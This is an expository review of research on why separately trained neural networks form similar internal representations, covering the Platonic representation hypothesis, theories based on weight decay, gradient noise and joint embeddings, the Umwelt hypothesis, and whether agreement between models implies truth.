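The peaks appeared even in a model whose training text contained only random numbers, where periodic patterns can't have helped. This is evidence against the rival explanation that models learn the peaks because periodic patterns help with arithmetic.

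All the altered texts kept each number about as common as before, so they don't test the effect of changing the frequencies. Replacing the numbers with ones drawn at random with equal probability should make the peaks disappear, and making multiples of seven more common than other numbers should produce a peak at period 7. Texts from a culture that counted in twelves should produce peaks at periods 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.

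The readable remainders are harder to explain because text, architecture and optimizer all affect them, and nobody can yet calculate the score from these factors. In eight published models, ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable. The remainder for 3 was unreadable in GPT-2, but scored 99.4 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 48.5 in a Falcon-Mamba model with 7 billion. For 7, only DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored well above chance (84.4). Neither a preference for multiples of ten nor size alone explains this pattern. We can't tell whether these models learned their remainders mainly from the contexts of numbers or from arithmetic in their training text, since either can be enough to produce them.

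### The comparison with biological evolution

Fu and colleagues take the term "convergent evolution" from biology, where it refers to similar traits that arise independently in different lineages. The standard example is the camera eye, found in both vertebrates and cephalopods such as squid. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The two eyes are also built differently. Light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly in a squid, but first passes through several other layers of cells in a vertebrate.

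Biologists disagree about how to define the term. *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution* (2015) distinguishes definitions that require only an independently evolved similarity from those that also require a particular process to have caused it. Stayton (2015) argues in *What does convergent evolution mean?* that unrecognised inconsistencies between such definitions have undermined biologists' inferences from convergence about the limits on evolution. Fu and colleagues include a cause in their definition, applying the term to systems that develop similar representations because of shared constraints. Using the term in this sense for a newly discovered similarity between networks would assume a cause that still had to be shown.

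The analogy with eyes fits the peaks badly. Vertebrates and squid each had to evolve a structure that their surroundings didn't supply, whereas the training text already contains the pattern of round numbers. Two networks can have the same peaks because both absorbed that pattern. The peaks also needn't be useful, whereas natural selection favours eyes because they help animals survive and reproduce.

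Readable remainders are a closer match. The frequencies alone don't produce them, and models can acquire them from ordinary text or from addition. Similarly, in biology, *Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* describes how different genetic routes can lead to the same trait. Some evidence also suggests that the remainders are useful, because a model trained on ordinary text later learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the model trained on random numbers. But ordinary text can also teach a model other things about numbers, so the difference may not be due to the remainders.

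The analogy with the evolution of eyes is weakest on independence. Every model in Fu and colleagues' experiments with altered text learned from versions of the same 10 billion tokens, and published models share a tokenizer or much of their text with others. Eyes are also less independent than they once seemed. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* explains that biologists changed their view when they discovered that very different animals use some of the same genes, such as Pax-6, to control eye formation, which is called deep homology. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* describes a common explanation, that the animals' eyes evolved independently, using simpler parts inherited from a common ancestor. Researchers can remove a shared element from a network's training and train it again, but they can't rerun the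 evolution of vertebrates and squid without those inherited parts.

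## Explaining convergence by the task and the learning process

Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM on the same text, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the Transformer's embeddings. The training text alone therefore doesn't determine how a network represents what it learns. Networks may also converge because a task has few good solutions, or because training favours the same solution each time. A network with only two weights shows how each could contribute to convergence.

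### What a task leaves open

Suppose that a network turns its input x into a hidden value h = ax and then into an output y = bh, and that its task is to compute y = 6x. Any weights with ab = 6 do this perfectly:

| Weights (a, b) | Hidden value for x = 1 | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 1 | 37 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 13 |
| (√6, √6) | 2.45 | 12 |

More examples can't distinguish between these solutions, because all of them give the right answer for every x. But many training procedures use weight decay, which adds a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among these solutions, that sum is smallest when the weights are equal in size, so the penalty selects either (√6, √6) or (−√6, −√6). The task determines only the product of the weights, so the penalty is what determines their sizes, and neither determines their shared sign.

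The same thing happens with whole layers. Let h = W₁x and y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix T, we can replace W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹. The outputs stay the same because T and its inverse cancel, but every hidden vector h becomes Th. So the task can fix the hidden vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. The penalty narrows this down. Any matrix M can be written as USVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch S along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. If the task requires W₂W₁ = M, the solutions with the smallest penalty have the hidden vectors

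h = Q √S Vᵀx,

where Q is any rotation or reflection. Two networks trained in this way may disagree about every neuron, but their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 and their Procrustes distance is 0.

This agreement depends on the networks receiving the same inputs. Suppose networks A and B must both report two numbers, x₁ and x₂, but B receives the second in smaller units, as 4x₂. B's two weights for this number must multiply to ¼, and the weight-decay penalty is smallest when each is ½. Apart from a rotation, A's hidden vector is (x₁, x₂) and B's is (x₁, 2x₂). If the two numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, CKA falls to 0.86. Pictures and sentences differ far more than two choices of units, so weight decay alone is a poor explanation of convergence between image networks and language models.

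### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks make networks more alike. They argued that a network of fixed size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. They wanted to explain why networks trained on difficult visual tasks come to resemble the brain.

One problem with this argument is that a harder task rules out some functions, but not necessarily different ways of representing the function that remains. In the two-weight network, requiring y = 6x for every x determines the function, yet infinitely many pairs of weights compute it.

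*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses the nonlinear functions inside a network to give the principle a mathematical form that avoids this problem. Suppose that network A applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to z₁ and z₂, while network B applies it to z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before this step, a linear map turns A's values into B's. After it, A's values bend where z₁ or z₂ crosses zero, while B's bend where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. A linear map can't move these bends, so it can no longer turn A's values into B's. If two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, the neurons between those layers must therefore correspond one to one, apart from scale.

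This applies only to neurons that the network uses, meaning those whose inputs cross zero on the data and whose outputs feed into a later layer. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used neurons that a network of the given design needs to solve it. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must match. For a task that needs 400 neurons, this guarantees that 80% match in a layer of 500, but only 10% in a layer of 4,000.

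Yamins and Nayebi then work backwards through the network. If a linear map relates two networks at the last layer compared, their neurons must match one to one in every earlier layer. This result holds for almost every choice of weights in minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons. The two researchers conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" for sufficiently strong tasks.

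Trained networks may not meet these conditions. Solving the same task doesn't guarantee a linear match at the last layer. The clock networks with frequencies 1 and 5 both add correctly, but no linear map turns one network's scores for the possible answers into the other's. Practical networks also aren't minimal. Chowers and Weiss froze a deep image network's first layer at random values and lost almost no accuracy, so the task hardly constrained that layer. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to test whether networks and brains are close enough to minimal, and whether training steers weights towards the exceptional cases.

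The paper cites a pattern that fits part of its account. In networks trained on ImageNet from different random seeds, representations match well up to a linear map just before each nonlinear step and much less well just after it. The match improves again in the next layer. But if the neurons corresponded one to one, up to positive scale factors, the networks would match just as well after the nonlinear step, so the correspondence between neurons is incomplete in these networks.

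Even a perfect correspondence wouldn't guarantee a high similarity score. If network B had four copies of a neuron that appears once in network A, the copies would have the same effect on CKA as one neuron with twice the activity. If both networks also shared one other neuron of equal variance, the score would again be 0.86.

### What the training objective determines

Related theorems concern identifiability. A representation is identifiable if all networks that reach the lowest possible loss share it, up to a stated set of transformations.

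Next-token prediction, the usual training objective of language models, doesn't identify a representation up to rotation. A language model gives each possible next token v the score h · w_v, where h is the vector for the text so far and w_v is the vector for the token. Replacing every h with Gh and every w_v with (Gᵀ)⁻¹w_v, for any invertible matrix G, leaves all the scores unchanged. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, conclude that this objective identifies h at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map could carry a linear probe over from one ideal model to another, but the same text might have different nearest neighbours in the two models.

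The representations of real language models seem to match more closely than the objective requires. Cheng and colleagues needed only a rotation and a single scale factor to move facts between models, and a more flexible conversion rarely did better. Something other than the objective must have limited how much stretching was necessary, perhaps the optimizer, weight decay or the similar ways in which companies set the starting weights.

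Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks the same question about models of a changing environment. A transducer has hidden states, receives actions and produces outputs. In one example, a transducer prints 010101... while the action is "continue" and repeats its current digit when the action is "stay". It needs only two hidden states, but a version with four behaves identically, and merging those four states in pairs gives the two-state version.

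In general, a behaviour may have several smallest transducers that can't be converted into one another, and Cifuentes proves that allowing small errors doesn't always make conversion possible. But for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear maps, the smallest version is unique up to an invertible linear map. Suppose two systems learn behaviours within ε of a common one that a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce. If ε is small enough, each system's smallest linear transducer maps to the smallest one for the common behaviour with an error of at most Γε. Allowing for this error matters because separately trained networks never learn exactly the same behaviour. But Γ depends on the behaviour and might be large, and the theorem applies to a network only if the network contains such a transducer. Cifuentes says that no experiment has yet found a linear transducer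 in a network.

### How gradient descent separates two inputs

In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe model the path that training takes to a solution, which theorems about the best possible solution leave out. They model two inputs at a time and assume the network is flexible enough that its maps from input to hidden vector and from hidden vector to output behave like arbitrary smooth functions. While two hidden vectors are close together, a smooth function between them is nearly a straight line, so van Rossem and Saxe apply gradient descent directly to the slopes of these lines. The architecture then affects the modeled learning dynamics only through two numbers, the effective speeds at which the two maps learn.

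If the initial weights are small, the squared distance between the hidden vectors ends at

c ‖x₂ − x₁‖ ‖y₂ − y₁‖,

where x₁ and x₂ are now the two inputs, y₁ and y₂ are their target outputs, and c depends on the two learning speeds. Inputs with targets four times as far apart end up twice as far apart in the hidden layer, and inputs with the same target end up together. The two-weight network obeys this formula with c = 1 if its weights are (√6, √6). Inputs one unit apart have targets six apart and hidden values √6 apart.

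Van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two learning speeds and compared the theory with networks trained on two inputs. Their default network had 20 layers of 500 neurons, and they varied its connections and nonlinear functions. Throughout training, the theory's predictions followed the distances between hidden vectors and between outputs, as well as a measure of progress towards the targets. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, the distance between one 0 and one 1 changed roughly as predicted, even though thousands of other images could have interfered.

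The account also predicts that networks with different seeds will form less similar representations when their initial weights are large, because the final distance between hidden vectors then depends on the inputs and the random start, and only a little on the targets. With extremely large initial weights, the hidden vectors begin so far apart that the straight-line approximation fails.

Because the formula includes the distance between inputs, it doesn't predict full agreement between networks that receive different kinds of data. In the example with different units, two cases that differ only in x₂ end up twice as far apart in network B as in network A, just as they did under weight decay. Learning from two inputs at a time therefore explains why different architectures might represent the same pictures similarly, but not why a language model's representations should match those of an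 image network.

### The noise in gradient descent

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify a feature of training that can remove the effect of different inputs. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each change to the weights from a few examples and takes steps of a finite size. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty on large gradients:

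average of ℓ + η × average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights and η is the step size. This penalty arises without anyone adding it.

It resolves the example with different units. The gradient for B's input weights grows with the total length of B's input vector, and this length multiplies the penalty for both x₁ and x₂. If the noise in the targets is equally strong for both numbers, B's hidden vector becomes about (1.7x₁, 1.7x₂), which is A's arrangement on a larger scale.

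Ziyin and Chuang prove a much more general version. They consider two deep networks without nonlinear functions, each placed between fixed invertible maps that stand for the rest of a larger model. The networks may have different depths and widths, and their inputs may be different invertible transformations of the same data. Among the solutions with the lowest ordinary loss, they show that for those with the smallest gradient penalty, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale. Most lowest-loss solutions don't match this way, because an invertible matrix T and its inverse can be inserted between any two layers without changing the network's output.

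This is more agreement than real networks show. By the same theorem, all the layers within one network should match each other. But in trained image networks, early layers respond to edges and later ones to objects. Wang and colleagues also found that a feature in one language model usually matches a feature at a similar depth in another. Nonlinear functions must therefore change the outcome substantially.

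The proof also requires the size of the remaining errors to be unrelated to the input. Language doesn't meet this condition, because the next word is nearly certain after "the United Nations Security" but could be many things after "my favourite food is". Ziyin and Chuang list other conditions under which perfect agreement fails, including unrelated training data and full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step.

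Weight decay creates a further complication, because it pulls in a different direction from the gradient penalty. For networks that use the common nonlinear function, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive the balance between any two layers i and j:

η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ(Wᵢ − Wⱼ).

G is a layer's average squared gradient, W is the sum of its squared weights, and γ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, G is the same for all layers. With weight decay but no gradient penalty, W is the same for all layers, as in the solution (√6, √6). Training with both weight decay and a gradient penalty leads to a solution between these two, so networks with different inputs would agree only in part.

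### Positive pairs and joint embeddings

Balestriero and LeCun's main theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA trains on pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs, such as two captions of one photograph. One term of the loss is low when the network gives both inputs in a pair similar vectors, and another term prevents it from giving every input the same vector.

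The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states. In each type of data, every state appears as a different item, such as a photograph or a sentence. If positive pairs connect the same states equally often in every type of data, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then separately trained networks learn the same arrangement of states, apart from a rotation. This follows because each photograph and each sentence stands for exactly one state, so the image network and the text network solve the same problem under different labels.

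The table of seasons from the discussion of training data shows when a solution is unique. Suppose positive pairs connect the seasons in the proportions given there. The network leaves out the pattern that is equal for all seasons. Of the remaining patterns, the two strongest tie at 0.9, and the next has a strength of 0.3. A network with two hidden dimensions learns both tied patterns. A network with one hidden dimension can learn either of them, so two such networks might have uncorrelated representations even if both are perfectly trained. The solution is unique only if the last pattern that fits is stronger than the next one.

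Xin Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that there is no gap if every pair consists of two observations of the same state, which is how Balestriero and LeCun informally describe a good pair. For example, one network could place a beach, a forest and a city at 1, −1 and 0, and another could place them at 1, 1 and −2, before rescaling. Both networks give the members of every pair identical positions, so both have the lowest possible loss, but the two sets of positions are uncorrelated. The theorem needs pairs that also connect different states, and it doesn't specify which ones.

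Real captions break another assumption, because "a dog on a beach" describes many different photographs. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions. The experiments are still informative as interventions. In one of them, the researchers trained text networks of the same size on the same captions of 29,000 photographs, changing only the objective. They then compared each with an image network that had never received any text:

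| Training of the text network | Neighbour overlap with the image network |
|---|---|
| Pairs from different captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
| Pairs from fragments of one caption | 0.047 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.042 |
| Next-token prediction on two joined captions of one photograph | 0.043 |
| None | 0.010 |

Joining the captions gave the next-token model information about which ones belonged together, but its score hardly changed. So the gain in the top row came from how the objective used that information, which is good evidence that the objective affects convergence.

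This result could mean that better pairs make a network agree more with all others, or that networks agree when their pairs connect similar things. In a further experiment that separates these explanations, Balestriero and LeCun trained one image network on pairs of different video frames and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. They then compared both with DINOv2, a widely used image model that also learned from crops. DINOv2 agreed more with the network trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132), as we would expect from the second explanation.

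They also measured how much each text network's representation depended on the scene and on the wording of a particular caption. In the 32 main directions, the scene accounted for 80% of the representation in the network trained on different captions and 61% in the next-token model. A second theorem uses these shares to calculate a lower bound on the squared distance from DINOv2 after the best rotation. For the network trained on different captions, the bound was 12.6 and the measured squared distance was 33.5 out of a possible 64, so wording is probably not the main remaining source of disagreement.

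On a larger scale, a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on texts for 940 million web images, reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger, reached 0.154. An image-captioning model generated two of the three training texts for each image, so some of the text network's advantage over Qwen may come from what a vision model included in the captions. Balestriero and LeCun report that pairing texts by image matched next-token prediction with 42 times fewer training samples, although Li objects that this figure mixes up repeated data and different definitions of a sample.

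Li accepts that the experiments show that the choice of pairs has an effect, but not that they test the theorem. With whole captions instead of fragments, the text network retrieved the correct caption first for 18.5% of test images, rather than 25%. Balestriero and LeCun think fragments help by keeping only what two captions have in common. But captions of different scenes can also share a fragment, such as "a dog runs", which might in practice link scenes that whole captions keep apart. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

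The other half of the objective in *LeJEPA*, the training method behind these networks, pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) compares several target shapes and finds that a mismatch between the target and the data's underlying structure distorts what the network learns. For example, the positions of an arm with two rotating joints form a doughnut-shaped surface, which doesn't fit into a Gaussian cloud without distortion. Two networks trained on the same pairs could therefore learn different representations because their designers chose different target shapes.

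### Noise, sample size and ability

All these accounts suggest a simple story in which better training brings networks closer to one solution. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, give reasons to doubt it. They study two identical linear networks that learn the same rule from separate, noisy samples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let R be the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. For small initial weights and inputs that vary along the same directions in both samples, the correlation between the networks' representations is

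R / (R + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and αR / (R + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

The table gives the correlation for R = 5. The last column gives the prediction error of such networks, calculated with the standard formula and divided by the strength of the signal.

| Examples per dimension (α) | Correlation between networks | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
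| 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

More data can make networks less alike. At α = 1, called the interpolation threshold, a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including its noise. Fitting different noise distorts each network differently, and the agreement disappears. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in agreement in small nonlinear networks and in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Replacing some labels with random ones reduced agreement between the CIFAR-10 networks. These pairs of networks started from the same initial weights, so they were less independent than networks with different seeds.

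Umar and Laio also conclude that networks can agree more without performing better on new data. With more than one example per dimension (α > 1), networks trained on stronger signals agreed more but had the same error. This result depends partly on measuring error in absolute terms. If the noise stays fixed while the signal grows, the absolute error stays the same, but the error relative to the signal shrinks. For α > 1, the correlation is exactly 1/(1 + relative error), so agreement and performance rise together. With less data, agreement can rise while performance falls. At α = 0.9, the networks have twice the relative error they have at α = 0.1, but agree almost four times as well.

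In this theory, unlike in the two-weight example, the networks' representations can differ only if the networks have learned different rules, because each network has a single output and training reduces its hidden layer to a single direction. Large language models might agree more than small ones simply because they learned from more text with less noise relative to the signal. Ability and similarity would then rise together without either causing the other.

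### When a theorem explains trained networks

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom in physics, which is simple enough to calculate exactly and gives intuition about harder cases. They also ask for theories with measurable predictions and explicit limits on where they apply. A theorem is only a how-possibly explanation unless real networks come close enough to its assumptions and its proposed cause makes a difference in their training.

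What counts as close enough depends on the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the pairs in two types of data connect states somewhat differently, the average (root-mean-square) distance between the networks after the best rotation is at most

2√2 × mismatch / gap.

For the seasons, with two dimensions and strengths scaled so that the constant pattern has strength 1, the gap is 0.32. A mismatch of 0.05 then limits the distance to 0.45, which is useful because the maximum possible is 2. In a network with 384 dimensions, neighbouring patterns might differ in strength by only 0.001. Even a mismatch of 0.01 would then put the limit at 28, which is more than the largest possible distance for that many dimensions, so the theorem would rule out nothing. The networks might still agree, since the actual distance was never more than 18% of the limit in 300 small simulated worlds, but the theorem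 wouldn't be the reason to expect them to.

Researchers could check the doubtful assumptions directly:

| Account | Doubtful assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Contravariance | Networks have no spare neurons | Remove neurons until performance starts to fall, and see whether the rest match better across networks |
| Learning from two inputs | Initial weights are small, and other inputs interfere little | Increase the initial weights and see whether agreement falls as predicted |
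| Gradient noise | Errors are unrelated to the input | Make the noise in the targets depend on the input, and measure how quickly agreement breaks down |
| Joint embeddings | Pairs connect the same states, with a gap | Estimate the connections from real captions and pictures, and measure the gap and the mismatch |

Passing one of these checks would show that a theorem applies, but another cause might still have a stronger effect. The accounts can be compared because their predictions differ for networks that receive the same information in different forms. Weight decay, and learning from two inputs at a time, should leave one network's hidden space stretched relative to the other's, while gradient noise should remove the stretch. A researcher could train pairs of nonlinear networks, giving the two networks in each pair the same data in different units. The training could be run with and without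 weight decay, and with small batches or the whole dataset at each step. If the stretch disappeared only with small batches and no weight decay, that would be strong evidence that gradient noise is a cause. If it remained in every case, agreement between networks with different inputs would need another explanation.

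## Explaining convergence by a shared reality

The theorems on gradient noise and joint embeddings apply to networks that receive the same information in different forms. They don't explain why a photograph and a sentence should carry the same information in the first place. The Platonic representation hypothesis offers a reason, which is that both record the same world. The argument of Huh and colleagues has six steps:

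1. Pictures, texts and other data are projections of one underlying world.
2. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so more tasks and more data leave fewer candidates.
3. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it.
4. Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, so they don't use their spare capacity on complicated ones.
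5. Networks that grow and take on more tasks therefore approach the same representation.
6. A statistical model of the world would be useful for many tasks and may be fairly simple, so this is the representation they approach.

The second step has the same weakness as the contravariance principle, because different networks can compute the same function with different representations. The third step assumes a single best representation. If several are equally good, larger networks can reach any of them. A preference for simplicity could favor one of them, but which one is simplest may depend on the architecture, so networks with different designs could still learn different representations.

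The sixth step has the least support. People took nearly all the photographs and wrote nearly all the texts, so the first five steps would hold equally well if networks were approaching a model of what people notice and record. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' preference for human-like systems may push networks towards human-like representations. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of text, but they compared published models, so they couldn't vary either factor separately.

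### The derivation for an idealised world

Huh and colleagues support the argument with a derivation. Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random, which is a form of contrastive learning. The best solution gives observations a and b the dot product

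f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose the world contains four equally common events: rain, puddles, sunshine and sunbathing. Near a rain event, the probability of another rain event is 1/2, of puddles 3/8, and of sunshine or sunbathing 1/16 each. If events occurred independently, the probability of puddles would be 1/4, so the PMI of rain and puddles is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. For rain and sunshine, it is about −1.39. As in Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences solve the same problem under different labels, so they learn the same dot products, up to a constant.

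The result requires that vectors with these dot products exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do in worlds where, among other conditions, no two different events occur together more often than chance. This excludes worlds with ordinary associations, such as the one between rain and puddles. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the vectors exist in the four-event example if the constant is large enough. The derivation also assumes contrastive learning, whereas most language models learn by next-token prediction, which constrains their vectors less. It doesn't involve network size, so the claim that larger networks are more alike depends on the earlier steps.

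A study of colour suggests that the idea can work with real data. Huh and colleagues arranged colours once by how often they occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and once by a language model's vectors for 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours. But colour is a favourable case, because three numbers are enough to describe it.

Most observations don't match events one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps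 a car in its lane might share little.

### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and a network's include its architecture, data and objective. Two systems form similar representations where these constraints overlap. A difference between their representations may reflect different constraints, and need not mean that one system is a worse version of the other. For example, a network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumours pick out different image features because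 their tasks differ.

Their evidence starts with differences between species. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that act as a star compass, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor while people have three, and migrating birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. In people, learning to read or long experience with Pokémon can produce specialised brain regions. Most conventionally trained image models rely on texture, while people rely more on overall shape, and training networks on different tasks produces different representations.

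The animal examples show that differences can be useful adaptations, but they are weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. A moth and a person receive different information and have different tasks, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems with rich inputs and many tasks. Networks provide a better test, but one of Bosch and colleagues' examples fits their own account badly. They cite systematic differences between networks that vary only in their random starting weights. Such networks share an architecture, data and an objective, so it is hard to see what their differences could be adaptations to.

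Bosch and colleagues concede that some representations may be universal. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, and every animal that moves has reason to represent one. Bosch and colleagues would explain such representations by an overlap between all Umwelten, without assuming that every system converges on one best model of the world. However, researchers can find an overlap to explain any similarity after the fact. For instance, Bosch and colleagues suggest that current networks form similar representations because they all share a human-centred Umwelt. This becomes testable if researchers name the relevant constraints in advance and train networks on data to which those constraints don't apply, such as smells or echoes.

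### Whether differences shrink or persist

Both accounts expect networks with similar data and tasks to be similar. They disagree about the differences that remain:

| Question | Shared reality | Overlapping constraints |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to differences as general-purpose networks grow? | They shrink, as far as the inputs carry the same information | They shrink only as far as the constraints agree |
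| What happens if tasks or senses differ? | The effect fades as tasks and inputs become richer | The effect persists |
| What are the remaining differences like? | Mostly errors peculiar to each network | Patterns common to networks under the same constraints |

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the first prediction with 55 language models. Using the models from the original study, they fitted a line relating ability to neighbour overlap with the vision model DINOv2, then extended it to newer models. When they measured ability by common-sense tests or by how well the models predicted ordinary text, the newer models partly followed the line. When they used four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the overlap levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than the newer models' own average would have. The vision models stayed the same, so the overlap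 might still rise if both kinds of model grew together.

They also enlarged the collection of captioned pictures from 1,024 to 15 million, so that a picture's ten nearest neighbours went from being the nearest 1% of the collection to the nearest 0.00007%. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models was stable if the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the collection. With ten neighbours among a million pictures, stronger language models no longer overlapped with DINOv2 more than weaker ones did.

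Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the fall occurs at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fall was much smaller for pairs of the same kind, even though the distances shortened equally for them. Shi and colleagues also argue that recalibration can remove a trend in centered kernel alignment (CKA) for the best-matching layers, so whether whole arrangements converge remains open. They point out that the Platonic claim, read strictly, requires networks to agree on all distances, while its main evidence concerns only which neighbours are nearest.

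Vision and language models might disagree because captions leave out information that is in the pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet pictures and captions of up to 500 words, written by a language model. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When models were compared on how they rank all pairs of pictures by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of that between two vision models. Six language models agreed almost perfectly (0.94 to 0.98) on the ordering of pictures within a class. The language models therefore seem to share a detailed arrangement that the vision models don't have, which fits the third prediction of the Umwelt account. Some of the agreement among language models may come from identical captions and overlapping training text.

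Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In their figures, however, agreement between vision and language falls short of agreement between two vision models by about the same proportion at both levels. It reached about 84% of the level for two vision models when they compared whole classes (0.79 against 0.94), and 77–85% when they compared pictures within a class.

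Differences in task also seem to affect representations, as they did in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of vision models. But each network in that comparison learned a single task, and the Platonic hypothesis is about networks that learn many. A fairer test would train networks of several sizes on each of two separate, broad mixtures of tasks, using the same photographs throughout. The result would favour a shared endpoint if, as the networks grew, the difference between representations from the two mixtures shrank towards the difference found between networks trained alike from different random seeds. If it levelled off well above that, the tasks would be a lasting cause of difference.

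So far, the results favour the Umwelt account for vision and language, because the differences vary with the type of data and have not clearly shrunk with scale. They can't rule out convergence at a much larger scale. Bosch and colleagues accept that a huge model might one day contain all Umwelten at once, but they expect only parts of it to resemble any particular animal.

### From agreement to truth

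Even if networks are approaching a model of the world, their agreement doesn't guarantee that what they agree on is true, because their training data may all contain the same error. Suppose every text dated the Battle of Agincourt to 1425 instead of 1415. Language models from every company would associate the battle with 1425 and place it near other events of the 1420s. Larger models would probably learn the wrong date more reliably, so their agreement would grow with scale.

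If the texts have a 90% chance of being right about the date and every network copies them faithfully, the date has a 90% chance of being right whether one network gives it or a hundred do. But if three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, and the two possible dates seemed equally likely beforehand, a date they all agree on has a 99.9% chance of being right.

Different kinds of data can supply some of this independence. If every text described flamingos as blue, a network trained on photographs would still group them with pink things, and comparing it with a language model could reveal the mistake. Agreement about colour between an image model and a language model is therefore better evidence than agreement between two language models. But photographs could not correct a wrong date for the Battle of Agincourt. Huh and colleagues expect false statements to decrease with scale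 only if the training data are a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements. Given that condition, the reason to expect truth is the quality of the data, and convergence adds little to it.

Real texts usually contain correct versions alongside errors, so a network might learn to prefer the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small Transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

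share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false solutions).

A network that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A network with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors in the text were random, but 48.8% when one false rule was applied consistently to each type of problem, or 49.3% when the solutions were also equally long. The same difference appeared in larger networks, with up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the consistent false version made up 60% of the text, the networks preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

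Krestnikov found one exception. When a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct version scored 55.6%. He also withdrew his earlier explanation that networks prefer whichever system is shorter to describe, after two experiments failed to support it. The study covers small models and mainly mathematics, but it suggests that training is better at filtering out scattered mistakes than consistent falsehoods, which are the kind of error that many networks would share.

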